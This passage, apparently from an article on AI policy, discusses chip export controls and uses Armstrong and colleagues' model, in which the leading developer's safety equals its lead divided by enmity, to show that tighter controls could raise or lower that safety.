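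Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping the export controls on chips, and in November members of both parties in Congress were trying to tighten them. Tighter controls may lengthen the American lead, which leaves more time for safety, but they may also make the race more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), so tighter controls could raise or lower it. If the lead doubled and enmity rose by half, the leader could still be a third safer. If the lead grew by only a quarter, with the same rise in enmity, the leader would have to be less safe than before.
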